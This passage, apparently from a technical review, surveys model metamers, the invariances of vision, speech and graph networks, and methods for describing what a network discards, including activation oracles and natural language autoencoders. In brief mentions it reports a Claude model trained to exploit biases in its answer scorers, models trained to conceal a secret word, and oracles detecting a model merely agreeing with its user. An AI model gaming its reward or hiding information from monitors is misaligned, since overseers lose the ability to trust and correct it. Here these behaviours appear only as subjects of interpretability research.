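Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, applied this idea to networks for vision and speech. They computed the code Φ(x) of a natural image x at a chosen layer, and started a second image x′ as faint random noise on a grey background. As in Badger's experiment with ResNet-50, gradient descent then adjusted the pixels of x′ to reduce

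‖Φ(x′) − Φ(x)‖ / ‖Φ(x)‖.

For example, if the photograph's code were (3, 4) and the noise image's code were (3, 1), this mismatch would be 3/5 = 0.6. The search ran for 24,000 steps. Whether x′ resembles the photograph affects the search only through the code.

A metamer's code never matches the original's exactly, so Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if it passed two checks. First, its code had to be closer to the original's than chance would explain. On three separate measures, the match had to fall outside the range found for a million random pairs of training examples. Second, the network had to give the metamer the same label as the original, because later layers can amplify a small remaining difference.

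Feather and colleagues asked people only to name what they saw or heard. In colour research, people judge whether two lights look identical, but that test would be too strict here, because people use their eyes for many tasks and could notice a difference that is irrelevant to naming the object. If a network's invariances match those of human recognition, people should give the metamer the same name as the original.

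### What people recognised

The vision experiments used 400 photographs from 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. Participants saw a photograph or a metamer for 0.3 seconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Guessing would be right about 6% of the time. No participant saw two versions of the same photograph. Feather and colleagues tested five networks trained on ImageNet and five trained on larger datasets.

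For all ten networks, people recognised metamers from early layers well, but their accuracy fell with depth and was near chance for the last layers. The networks classified these metamers as accurately as the original photographs. Many late-layer metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers showed no reliable pattern, such as a tendency to mistake bears for dogs.

Two speech networks gave similar results. Participants heard a two-second clip and typed the word in the middle, choosing from 793 words. Recognition dropped sharply for late-layer metamers, which sounded like noise.

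Poor matching does not seem to explain these failures. The correlation between a metamer's code and its original's code was typically close to 1, and how well the codes matched did not predict how recognisable the metamer was.

Each failure shows that a network gives nearly the same code to two inputs that people would name differently. This is not necessarily excess invariance, because an image that looks like noise has no correct label. Perfectly recognisable metamers would not show that a network had learned anything about objects, because a network that only copied its input would have them too.

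The networks that failed included some of the best available models of the visual brain. At the time of the experiments, four of the first five networks ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th and 11th on a benchmark of how well networks predict brain responses. Across a wider set of 26 vision networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant relation between how well a network predicted activity in four visual areas and how recognisable its metamers were.

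### Changing how the network learns

One possible cause of the mismatch is training on labels, which people mostly learn without. Feather and colleagues tested four self-supervised networks, which learn from unlabelled images by giving similar codes to different crops of the same picture. Some had more recognisable metamers at intermediate layers, but people were again close to chance for the final layers, so labels are not the main cause.

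Another possible explanation is texture, which ordinary image classifiers rely on more than people do. Training on images with altered textures makes classifiers rely more on shape, but it did not make the metamers more recognisable.

Adversarial training, which makes networks robust to slight misleading changes, made metamers considerably more recognisable. This held for all five vision networks trained this way, though their late-layer metamers were still less recognisable than photographs. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this effect. Adversarial training mostly helped the speech networks too, and helped more when the misleading changes were made to a simulated inner ear's output instead of to the sound itself.

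Making a network more robust does not necessarily make its invariances more human. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, those that resisted misleading changes better did not have significantly more recognisable metamers. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. One blurred its activity before reducing the resolution, and the other began with filters modelled on the visual cortex, with noise added to them during training. The version with blurring had much more recognisable metamers, mainly at intermediate layers.

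Robustness and invariance are separate properties here too. A network may give a photograph the same label as every image that people cannot tell apart from it, and still give it the same internal code as an image that people cannot name.

### Invariances peculiar to one network

Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on all the others. Networks trained on similar photographs mostly failed to recognise late-layer metamers of a standard ResNet50. Across 219 layers of vision networks and 144 layers of speech networks, the metamers that other networks recognised were largely the ones that people recognised.

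This suggests that much of the mismatch with people is specific to each network. If recognising objects required a certain invariance, every network that recognises objects well would have it, and would recognise the metamers that result from it. When a second network fails to recognise a metamer, it must be sensitive to a change that the first one ignores. Metamers of adversarially trained networks were easier for other networks to recognise, so this training probably removes some network-specific invariances instead of adding new ones.

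Two networks can agree on all natural data and still have different invariances. Suppose an input has two numbers, a and b, which are always equal in natural data. One network has learned to encode the input as a, and the other as b. For natural inputs such as (3, 3), the two codes are identical, and neither network gives two different natural inputs the same code. If we search for a metamer of (3, 3) for the first network, starting from the noise (0.2, −0.1), the gradient changes only a, so the search ends at (3, −0.1). The first network encodes this input as 3, but the second encodes it as −0.1.

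The first network's invariance to b matters only when an input breaks the pairing of a and b. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that many different functions fit the same training data, so it is not surprising that networks differ on unusual inputs. Their experiments show that peculiar invariances exist, but not how often these invariances affect the classification of ordinary photographs.

Individual people might also have invariances that others don't share. Nobody can generate metamers for an individual person in this way, because the search needs access to the system's internal responses and their gradients. Feather and colleagues argue that recognition doesn't inevitably produce such invariances, since changes in the networks' training and design reduced them. This is a good argument about networks, but it doesn't show how much people differ from one another.

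### What a search from noise finds

The starting point also affects which metamer the search finds. For a linear encoder, gradient descent never changes the part of the starting image that lies in the null space, so it ends at the metamer closest to the starting noise. If a linear map reduced 150,528 pixel values to 2,048 numbers, more than 98% of the independent directions in the image would keep their starting values. The photograph is in the same preimage, but the search would almost never reach it.

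Real networks are not linear, so this describes their metamers only roughly, but it gives a reason to expect metamers unlike any image in the training data. Feather and colleagues note that their search may not sample all of a network's metamers evenly. They argue that uneven sampling cannot explain why unrecognisable metamers exist, since finding one proves they exist, but that it could exaggerate the differences between networks.

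Leftover noise alone is unlikely to explain why metamers from late layers were hard to recognise. The starting pixels had a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of only 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an ordinary picture of a bear would remain visible through the noise. The pattern that the search added for late layers must therefore have been hard to recognise. Adversarially trained networks with the same architecture also produced far more recognisable metamers from the same kind of starting image.

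Feather and colleagues steered the search towards smooth images. This made the metamers of a standard AlexNet more recognisable, but still less recognisable than those of an adversarially trained AlexNet, and far less recognisable than photographs. Smoothness is only one property of natural images, so a search that stays closer to natural images might give a different result.

### Stretch-and-Squeeze

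In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) introduce *Stretch-and-Squeeze*, a method that searches for images as different as possible from a reference image that still keep the activation of one chosen unit close to its value for the reference. The images come from a generator, a network trained on natural images that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. The method varies this list with an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradients. The difference between images can be measured in pixels or in the activations of a middle or late layer.

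The algorithm ranks one candidate above another if it is at least as good on both goals and better on one. For example, a candidate that is 250 away from the reference and changes the unit's activation by 5 ranks above one that is 200 away with the same change. It ranks neither above nor below a candidate that is 300 away with a change of 8, which is better on distance but worse on activation.

A "late-layer" result therefore means something different for Stretch-and-Squeeze than for metamers. A late-layer metamer has nearly the same code as the original at that layer. Stretch-and-Squeeze changes the late layer's code as much as possible while keeping only one later unit nearly fixed. In the main experiments, that unit was the score for a class such as "cup".

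For a robust ResNet50, moving away from the reference in pixels mostly changed brightness and contrast. Moving away in a middle layer changed texture and colour, and in a late layer, the viewpoint or the number of objects. Twenty-five people then classified such images into 12 categories. They recognised images from the robust network more often than those from the standard one, in line with Feather and colleagues' findings. Images that differed from the reference in the late layer were the easiest to recognise among those from the standard network, but the hardest among those from the robust one.

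Tausani and colleagues also generated metamers of the same 120 photographs and gave both kinds of image to other networks. The table shows how often six robust networks named the right category, since robust networks agreed closely with people in the earlier test. Guessing would be right 8% of the time.

| Stage matched (metamers) or changed (Stretch-and-Squeeze) | Metamers, standard network | Metamers, robust network | Stretch-and-Squeeze, standard network | Stretch-and-Squeeze, robust network |
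|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 99% | 99% | 22% | 94% |
| Middle layer | 88% | 99% | 26% | 86% |
| Late layer | 12% | 99% | 64% | 89% |

The low recognition figure of 12% may partly reflect a failed search, because the standard network's late-layer metamers in this comparison were poor matches. Their codes were on average 357 away from the codes of the photographs, hardly closer than the codes of two different photographs of the same class, which were 385 apart. In the robust network, the corresponding distances were 8 and 239. Feather and colleagues designed their checks to exclude such cases from their own experiments.

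The Stretch-and-Squeeze images help test whether metamers are unrecognisable because the search for them starts from noise. When the search moved away from the reference in pixels, other networks correctly classified only 22% of the images it produced for the standard network, even though the generator tends to produce natural-looking pictures. A standard network can therefore respond strongly to an unrecognisable image even when the search doesn't start from noisy pixels.

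But these images are much less constrained than metamers. The search holds only one class score roughly fixed, while the other 999 can change freely, and another class could even score highest. In one test on 77 class units of the robust network, the unit's activation fell by 34% on average. It usually remained high compared with the response to photographs, because the reference images were artificial ones designed to excite each unit as much as possible. Two images that give one unit similar activations may still have completely different codes, so the method shows which changes have limited effect on that unit, not what the layer has discarded.

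This difference may also explain the opposite trends. A late layer of a robust network probably represents much of what people use to recognise an object, so a large change in that layer's code makes the object harder to recognise. In the standard network, maximising the change in pixels can produce large visible changes that barely affect the unit. Maximising the change in the late layer does not directly favour such changes, so the generator's pictures may stay more natural.

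The decline with depth does not occur in all robust networks. The robust network in the main experiments was trained to resist changes limited in total size. Tausani and colleagues also tested one trained to resist changes limited at each pixel. Other networks trained with the per-pixel limit recognised its images equally well or better when the search moved away from the reference in deeper layers.

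### Matching several networks at once

If much of the mismatch is specific to each network, an image that matches the original in several networks at once should be easier for people to recognise. In the example with two numbers, where the original is (3, 3), any input (3, b) matches it in the first network and any input (a, 3) matches it in the second. Only (3, 3) itself matches in both.

Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, searched for metamers shared by groups of three or four networks. The search ran for 40,000 steps, switching every ten steps to match the next network's code. Other networks recognised about 42% of the resulting late-layer metamers on average, while the figure in earlier experiments was usually below 20%. Groups of convolutional networks gave recognisable late-layer metamers, but groups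 of standard transformers did not. Robust transformers gave natural-looking images that other networks often failed to recognise.

Lukas and colleagues attribute the improvement to invariances that all the networks share because the task requires them. A simpler explanation is that an image that must match more codes can differ less from the original. Four codes of 2,048 numbers impose up to 8,192 conditions on the image instead of 2,048. Matching the code of a single network that outputs 8,192 numbers would help to distinguish the two explanations.

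Recognition of early-layer metamers averaged only about 48%, although an early layer usually preserves most of an image. This may be because search steps that improved the match with one network partly undid the match with another.

Lukas and colleagues call the metamers from convolutional networks more human-like, but they based this on other networks' responses and image-quality measures, not on human judgements. Other networks' responses did predict human judgements in Feather and colleagues' experiments, where each metamer matched a single network. Those responses may be less reliable for images made to match several networks at once, because such images could depend on quirks that networks share but people don't.

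### Metamers of graph networks

A graph is a set of nodes connected by edges, such as research papers connected by citations. Each node has a list of features, such as which words appear in the paper. A graph network computes each node's code from the node's own features and those of its neighbours. In *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) kept the edges fixed, replaced the features with random ones, and adjusted those until the first layer's activity matched its activity on the original graph.

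The new features were very unlike the original ones. For one standard type of graph network on the dataset Cora, the cosine similarity between the two averaged 0.11, where 1 means they point in the same direction. But the network predicted the same class as before for 96.4% of the nodes. On PubMed, which has continuous features, the similarity was 0.22 and 99.9% of the predictions stayed the same.

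Xu and colleagues interpret this as too much invariance. People cannot easily judge a list of node features, so the researchers used cosine similarity in place of a human judge. A network scores badly if its predictions stay the same while the features change greatly, even if it is correctly ignoring a large set of irrelevant features. The metamers therefore show strong invariance, but not that it is a mistake.

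Xu and colleagues also searched for metamers by keeping the features and changing the edges. The graphs they found were almost identical to the originals by a standard measure of structure, yet only about 80% of the predictions matched. They suggest that the two networks they tested have no metamers that differ only in their edges. That conclusion is too strong to draw from a failed search, especially since gradient methods are poorly suited to adding and removing whole edges.

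Standard graph networks provide another simple counterexample. Six nodes with identical features can be connected either as one ring or as two separate triangles. Every node has two neighbours with the same features as its own, so the network gives every node the same code in both graphs. Xu and colleagues themselves mention the general theorem that these networks cannot distinguish certain graphs. Such cases may be rare in real data, where nodes differ in their features.

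Evidence for peculiar invariances is weaker for graph networks than for image networks. Xu and colleagues trained six types of graph network on metamers of PubMed generated from the same or other types, then tested them on the original data. The largest drop in accuracy was less than five percentage points, from 75.8% to 71.1%, although they describe some drops as dramatic. Metamers of one network therefore retained most of the information that another needed to learn the task. This test is also easier than Feather and colleagues' comparison, where the other networks had to recognise metamers without training on them.

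### Starting from human perception

All these methods start with a network's invariances and test whether people or other networks share them, so they cannot find differences that people miss but a network's representation preserves. Kamao and colleagues looked for such differences by using human answers to guide the search.

Their experiment altered a photograph step by step in directions taken from a robust ResNet50. They summarised each of three layers by how strongly its filters were active together, regardless of position, and an analysis of 1,000 photographs then gave three main directions of variation per layer. In each trial, a participant saw the original and the altered image in random order, then a repeat of one of them, and had to say which had been repeated. The alteration became smaller after two correct answers in a row and larger after each mistake. This procedure settles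 where the chance of two correct answers in a row is 50%, so the chance p of one correct answer is about 71% (p² = 0.5).

Eight people looked at a fixed point while the images appeared to one side. Changes based on the first layer had to be much larger than changes based on a middle or late layer before people noticed them. This was true whether the size of a change was measured by the contrast of the difference between the two images or by any of three other measures of image similarity. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network's early layer matches human perception less well than its later layers do.

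This result is compatible with Feather and colleagues' finding that recognition failed mainly for late layers, because the two experiments measure opposite errors. Every alteration in Kamao and colleagues' experiment changes the network's summary, so an alteration that people do not notice is a difference that the network preserves. In Feather and colleagues' experiment, an unrecognisable metamer preserves the network's code but loses what people need to name the object. An early layer can retain details that people fail to notice, while a late layer of the same network discards structure that they rely on.

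The tasks also differ, since a person can notice that an object has changed without giving it a new name. Listeners can usually identify a word whoever says it, and still recognise the speaker's voice. Feather and colleagues suggest that the brain may represent the word and the voice separately instead of discarding either. If so, human recognition may depend less on treating different inputs as the same than the comparison with single-task networks implies, and training networks on several tasks could make their invariances more like ours.

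## Why discarded features are hard to describe

A metamer shows that a network gives two inputs nearly the same code, but someone still has to work out how the inputs differ. Rombach and colleagues observe that an investigator has to portray the discarded features, so the question is how fully they can be portrayed.

A person who sees only shades of grey and has never heard of colour would see no difference between a red card and a green card of equal brightness. She could describe the cards' shape, texture and brightness, but nothing she sees would suggest that there is anything else to describe. An investigator who studies only a network's codes is in the same position. Five premises explain why, and each faces a serious objection.

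### Premise 1: The code alone does not reveal the value of a discarded feature

If a red 7 and a green 7 have the same code, so that Φ(x) = Φ(x′), then g(Φ(x)) = g(Φ(x′)) for every function g, whether g is a linear probe, an image generator or a language model that writes descriptions. One can still guess the colour when it is related to something the code keeps. If nine out of ten 7s are red, "red" is a good guess for any 7, but that will also be the guess for the green 7.

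This reasoning is valid, but it requires exact invariance, and trained networks are often only approximately invariant, which leaves traces of the feature in the code. Suppose that red ink raises one number in the code by 0.01 and green ink lowers it by 0.01, while other features scatter it with a standard deviation of 0.1. The code for a single image reveals almost nothing about the ink, but the averages over 450 red and 450 green images would differ by about three standard errors. To compute those averages, an investigator must already know which images are red, so they could use such a faint trace to confirm a suspicion about ink color but would be unlikely to discover the effect that way.

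### Premise 2: A description needs something outside the code

The outside help may be the inputs, another representation or a list of concepts. The person in the example could hold a red filter in front of the cards. The red card would stay light and the green one would turn dark, so she could tell them apart. An investigator who suspects that a network ignores ink colour can test this even more simply, by changing the ink and checking whether the code changes.

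Rombach and colleagues use all three kinds of help: images, an autoencoder that retains what the classifier's code has lost, and concepts, which they supply through pairs of images. For "smiling", each pair shows either two smiling people or two people who are not smiling. Another network learns to put what the two images in each pair have in common in a separate part of the code.

The weights of a linear map show everything it discards, because its null space contains every lost direction. For example, the weights of (a, b, c) → (a, b + c) show, without any example inputs, that the map loses b − c. But they do not show what b − c means. It is a contrast if b and c are neighbouring pixels, but not if they are a patient's temperature and pulse. In a nonlinear network, the weights determine whether any two given inputs share a code, but they do not provide a comparable list of lost directions,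 because the null directions change from one input to another. Describing what a network discards therefore still requires information from outside the code, and the weights are one useful source of it.

### Premise 3: The network loses most of the input's variation, so every summary selects

Reading out ResNet-50's 148,480 null directions at one per second would take about 41 hours, and the list would apply to only one image.

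A summary has to be informative as well as true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) makes this point about descriptions of what a code contains. "The model is processing text" is true of every code in a language model and therefore useless. The paper measures a statement's informativeness as −log μ, where μ is the share of codes for which it is true. In base 2, a statement true of every code scores 0 bits, and one true of one code in 1,024 scores 10. One could similarly rank statements about what a network discards by how many networks they fit. "The last layer does not record every pixel exactly" fits nearly all image classifiers, so it gives little information about any one of them.

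Most of these directions arguably do not matter, because photographs vary in far fewer ways than arbitrary arrays of pixels. An investigator could rank the lost directions by how much real photographs vary along them and describe only the first few. That would make the summary manageable, but its contents would depend on the choice of photographs and the ranking rule. In a collection of X-rays, a small tumour changes few pixels in few images, so it would rank low despite its importance.

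### Premise 4: Preimages have no preferred axes

Suppose the images sharing a code differ only in the hues of the ink and the background. One could describe this variation by the two hues, or by their average and difference. Both descriptions cover the same images.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove a general result of this kind in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They assume that a few independent factors, such as an object's size and position, generate the data, and they call a representation disentangled if changing one factor changes only one of its entries. They show that there are always infinitely many ways to mix two or more such factors so that every new factor depends on every old one, while the distribution of the data stays the same.

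The simplest case has two factors, s and t, that independently follow standard normal distributions. Define

u = (s + t)/√2 and v = (s − t)/√2.

Like s and t, the variables u and v are independent and follow standard normal distributions, and either pair can generate the same images. An unsupervised method is trained on the images without labels, so it cannot determine which pair is the true one. A representation that disentangles s and t must entangle u and v.

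Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets. The random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Some models separated the factors well, but identifying those models seemed to require labels.

However, the theorem covers arbitrary data, and real data may have structure that favours some factors. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that a model may naturally converge to the true factors. Assumptions about how the factors combine can also help. If s and t are spread evenly between −1 and 1, their values fill a square. In terms of u and v, the square becomes a diamond, so u and v are not independent, because v must be zero when u is at its maximum. A method that allows only linear mixing can therefore identify the original axes. If nonlinear mixing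 is also possible, the theorem applies again.

The lack of preferred axes matters less when the network loses every direction of variation in question. If the code records neither hue, we can describe the loss correctly using either the two hues or their average and difference as axes. The choice of axes becomes important when the code keeps one combination of the hues and loses another. If it keeps the average and loses the difference, we can describe the loss in a few words using the second pair of axes, but using the first makes it look like two partial losses.

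### Premise 5: The loss may match no human concept, or occur only for some inputs

Many late-layer metamers look like noise to people and are unrecognisable even to other networks, so there may be no word for what separates them from the original photographs. Even when a feature is familiar, the network may discard it only under certain conditions. A ReLU, for example, discards a number only when it is negative.

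Systematic testing takes many more changes when a network discards an attribute only in some contexts. Suppose an investigator has 30 yes-or-no attributes and can change each one separately. Testing all of them on one image takes 30 changes. Testing each attribute under every combination of the other 29 would take 30 × 2²⁹ changes, or about 16 billion.

On the other hand, people can learn new concepts from examples. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018) examined which images strongly activate individual units in VGG-19. Some units stayed strongly active under small local distortions of their preferred pattern. Others responded to a repeating texture regardless of its phase (the exact position of its stripes). Both properties can be described briefly, though neither is an everyday concept like "smiling". The units were in low to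 intermediate layers, so it remains unclear whether the information late layers discard is as easy to describe.

### Images and dictionaries of what is present

Feature visualisation, a common interpretation method, cannot list the features a network discards because it starts from the network's activity. It adjusts an image until a chosen unit responds as strongly as possible. Suppose the unit computes b + c, where b and c are the brightnesses of two pixels, and the search keeps b² + c² at or below 2. The search returns (1, 1). The image (2, 0) would produce the same response, but it lies outside the limit, so the unit appears to respond best to equally bright pixels. Every image has to give an ignored feature some value, and a viewer cannot tell whether the unit's response depends on that value.

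*Diverse feature visualizations* maps the whole set of images that strongly activate a unit, and reports that repeating the usual search from different random starts did not reveal the invariances. The images can also mislead about what the unit responds to. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks whose visualisations showed arbitrary patterns unrelated to their normal behaviour. They also proved that the method is reliable only for an extremely small set of functions.

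A feature missing from the input is different from one missing from the code. *What is Missing?* (2026) studies units that respond when a concept is absent from an image. Maximising such a unit's response produces a picture without the concept, so the picture cannot show which concept the unit tracks. The code still records the concept, since adding it to the image lowers the unit's response. Adding a discarded concept would not change any unit's response.

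The second method uses a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of directions in the code and expresses each code as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers label a direction by looking at the inputs that activate it most. If a red 7 and a green 7 have the same code, they activate the same directions, so no direction can represent the difference in color.

Missing dictionary entries are an unreliable guide to what a network has discarded, because the dictionary may have gaps of its own. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes such a gap in a dictionary for a version of the language model Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers had trained the model to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score its answers. The dictionary, which was trained on general text, had entries for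 individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the general idea of exploiting the scoring system. Earlier work had located a feature for that idea at the same layer, so the entry is probably missing because of the text used to train the dictionary, not because the model discarded the idea.

### Comparing with a model that keeps the feature

Suppose the person who sees only grey has a companion who sees colour. She numbers the backs of 20 cards that look identical to her, and the companion calls each one "red" or "green". She shuffles them and asks again. If all 20 answers match, luck is an implausible explanation, since random answers would match about once in a million attempts. She now knows that the cards differ and which ones belong together. By repeating the test with fruit, she could learn that the difference is related to ripeness. She can therefore describe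 some of what she cannot see.

A second network can play the companion's part. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Difference Explanations*, introduced a method, RDX, that finds images which one network places close together and another does not. For each image, it ranks all the others by their distance in network A and again in network B. If another image has rank r_A in the first network and r_B in the second, the method computes

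G = tanh(γ · (r_A − r_B) / min(r_A, r_B)),

where γ controls how quickly G approaches its limits of −1 and 1. If the other image is the nearest neighbour in A but ranks 101st in B, the fraction is −100. Ranks of 500 and 600 also differ by 100, but the fraction is only −0.2, because neither network considers the images similar. Pairs with strongly negative values are close in A but not in B. A clustering algorithm then collects such pairs into small groups of images for a person to inspect.

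In one test, the researchers trained one network to give a digit and its vertically flipped version the same label, and a second network to give them different labels. RDX correctly showed that the first network mixed flipped and unflipped 6s, 7s and 9s. In another test, they represented photographs of birds by scores for 112 concepts and then deleted the score for "spotted wing". RDX produced a group that mixed birds with and without spots, which the reduced representation could no longer separate well. A dictionary method produced almost the same groups for the full and reduced representations, and those groups were unrelated to spots.

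RDX describes a missing feature with a group of images, so it does not need a word for it. This partly answers the worry about discarded features that match no human concept, although someone still has to recognise what the images have in common. Kondapaneni and colleagues note that a few images cannot easily convey a quality such as roundness, which varies by degree across many kinds of object. The method also compares every pair of images, and they have tried it on at most about 5,000 images.

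A difference in grouping does not prove that a network has discarded anything. When the researchers compared CLIP with a version trained further on photographs of plants and animals, the further-trained version grouped red maples in autumn colours tightly. The original grouped them more loosely but did not mix them with the other species in the comparison, so the distinction was weaker rather than absent. In *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025), the same researchers likewise describe concepts found in one network as "not well represented" in the other.

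*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares two language models by training a crosscoder, a single dictionary, on the codes of both. Ordinary crosscoders favour features that both models share, because a shared feature helps to reconstruct both sets of codes, so Jiralerspong and Bricken reserve some entries for each model. When they compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, they found a feature for American exceptionalism only in Llama and one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party only in Qwen. Strengthening or weakening the Qwen feature changed how Qwen answered politically sensitive questions.

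In tests on artificial data with known answers, reserving entries recovered more of the concepts that belonged to only one model, but usually produced more false alarms. Some of these were shared concepts that the method wrongly assigned to one model and would report as missing from the other. Even when a concept does belong to only one model, the other model has not necessarily lost part of its input. For example, it can keep every word of a political text without representing the attitude that the first model has learned.

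Comparing a network with a reference reveals only the information that the network discards and the reference keeps. If both ignore colour, the comparison will not show that colour was lost. Raw pixels or a good autoencoder would avoid this problem, but would bring back the overwhelming number of differences that nobody cares about. The most useful reference is a model that keeps what matters for the purpose at hand and little else, and choosing it requires some idea of what matters.

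### Could a description in words report an absence?

Researchers have also trained language models to describe another model's codes in plain words. The *activation oracles* of Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) receive a prompt in which codes replace some of the words, along with a question about those codes. The *natural language autoencoders* of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not need a question. One model, the verbaliser, turns a code into a short text, and a second, the reconstructor, estimates the code from that text. Training rewards accurate estimates. In experiments, the reconstructed codes accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

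Neither method can report the value of a discarded feature. A verbaliser could in principle state that colour is missing, but training it to reconstruct codes does little to reward such statements. "The code does not record ink colour" would be true of every code from the network, so it would not help the reconstructor distinguish between codes.

The verbaliser may instead invent plausible details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a specific chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such false details usually fit the general theme. The descriptions also miss 20% to 40% of the variation in the codes, so a topic's absence from a description is not good evidence that the code lacks it.

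Denamganaï attributes part of the problem to the training objective, which compares each reconstruction with one code and never requires a description to rule anything out. To test this, the study compared the reconstructor's output from a code's own description with its output from a rival description. The code's own description gave the closer reconstruction in all 320 comparisons with a description of a different conversation. When the rival differed only by a single false claim, the original gave the closer reconstruction just 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, this is not clearly better than guessing.

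Direct questions about missing information have not worked well. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, gave a model complete and incomplete versions of 25 problems. In one, the complete version gave a swimming pool's length and width, and the incomplete version gave only its area. They took codes from 54 short passages whose wording did not reveal which version the model had received. The oracle gave the same classification for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases. It reported missing information in 59% of the complete problems and never correctly identified what was missing from the incomplete ones. In this test, the information was missing from the prompt, and the model's code could in principle have recorded its absence. Information missing from the code itself should be harder to report.

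An oracle's "no" is also weak evidence that a feature is absent. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found that oracles based on Qwen often answered "No" regardless of the question. On one task, detecting whether a model was merely agreeing with its user, an oracle's answers were 50% accurate. Yet its relative scores for "Yes" and "No" ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 83% of the time. The researchers also suspect that an older set of training questions encouraged guessing, because its answers were often hard to recover from the codes.

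Repeated sampling may provide a better warning. In one test, an oracle asked to name a secret word was correct 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only the cases in which at least eight of ten sampled answers agreed, 94.3% were correct, but only 19.4% of cases remained. Disagreement may therefore indicate that the code lacks the detail, though it can also mean that the oracle cannot read it. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that asking oracles for a numerical confidence rating gave no useful signal. The best results came from giving the oracle a list of possible answers and scoring each one, which again requires someone to know what to look for.

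An oracle's training can also make it worse at reporting a particular concept. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained models to use a secret word internally without disclosing it, then trained oracles on those models' codes. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models with other secret words and 35% for oracles trained on models with the same secret word. Probes could still find the word inside the oracles that failed to name it. One possible reason for the failure is that a concept present in every training example does not help distinguish one example from another, so the oracle learns to ignore it.

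Conversely, an oracle may name something that the code does not contain. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, asked questions such as which currency a country uses. On average, a language model that saw only the original text answered at least as well as the methods that read codes. An oracle that can fill gaps from general knowledge might report that an apple is red even though the code has lost the colour.

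A description of the difference between two codes can still omit what was subtracted, although this approach looks more promising because it supplies a reference. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) combined the codes of single words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman". At the position of the word itself, the verbaliser's descriptions named the expected fourth word, here "queen", 80% to 87% of the time, but almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

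They also subtracted an original model's codes from those of a fine-tuned version, and could usually recover a secret word that fine-tuning had added. Reversing the subtraction might describe what fine-tuning had removed, but it would not reveal anything that both models discard.

### Which difficulties are unavoidable

Two of these difficulties are fundamental, so a larger describer or more data would not remove them. No method can recover a discarded value from the code alone, and summarising everything a network loses requires choosing which differences matter and which axes to describe them with.

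The remaining difficulties are practical. Anyone with access to the network can check whether two inputs share a code, test a suspected feature by changing it, or compare the network with one that keeps more. It is harder to find a discarded feature that nobody suspects and no available reference model keeps. Current describers are poorly suited to this because their training does not reward them for reporting what a code lacks. A describer might learn to do so if it were trained to explain how pairs of inputs with the same code differ. Producing informative pairs requires a way to find realistic inputs that map to the same code.

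## Showing what was discarded by sampling inputs with the same code

Researchers can show what an encoder discards by displaying several realistic inputs that share a code, because whatever differs between them is missing from the code. To find such inputs, they have to invert the encoder, going from a code back to an input. Early methods return one image per code, while later methods can sample any number.

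### Searching for a matching image

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, start from random noise and use gradient descent to find an image x that minimises

‖Φ(x) − z‖² / ‖z‖² + λR(x),

where z is the code of a photograph. The first term measures how badly the two codes match, as in the search for a metamer. The second is a prior, a penalty on images that look unnatural, and λ sets its strength. Their prior keeps pixel values within the usual range and penalises large differences between neighbouring pixels.

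Mahendran and Vedaldi tested the method on a version of AlexNet and expressed the remaining mismatch as a percentage of the average distance between the codes of different photographs. For the class scores, the mismatch was 5.3% with a weak smoothness penalty and 8.5% with one a hundred times stronger. They used the strong penalty for the late layers because weak ones gave images that barely resembled photographs. Repeated searches for the same code returned different images. For a photograph of a flamingo, the images recovered from the last layers showed several birds, or parts of birds, at various positions and sizes, which suggests that those layers record little about where the bird is or how many there are.

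Kansy, Raël and colleagues (2023), in *Controllable Inversion of Black-Box Face Recognition Models via Diffusion*, explain why such a search strays from natural images. Let p(x) be the probability of an image among real photographs, and let p(z|x) be high when the image's code is close to z. The images an investigator wants to see follow the distribution p(x|z), and Bayes' rule gives

∇ log p(x|z) = ∇ log p(z|x) + ∇ log p(x),

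where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the pixels. Gradient descent on the mismatch follows only the first term on the right. It therefore ends at a matching image near its starting point, however unlikely that image is as a photograph. A smoothness penalty is a crude substitute for the second term.

*From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (Shu, 2026) notes that the image a search returns depends on the search's starting point, penalty and prior. Instead of searching, Shu's method passes an estimate backwards through the operations the network performed on the original input. The result illustrates what the code retains from that input, but it does not show an invariance because it is not a second input with the same code.

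### The average of a preimage

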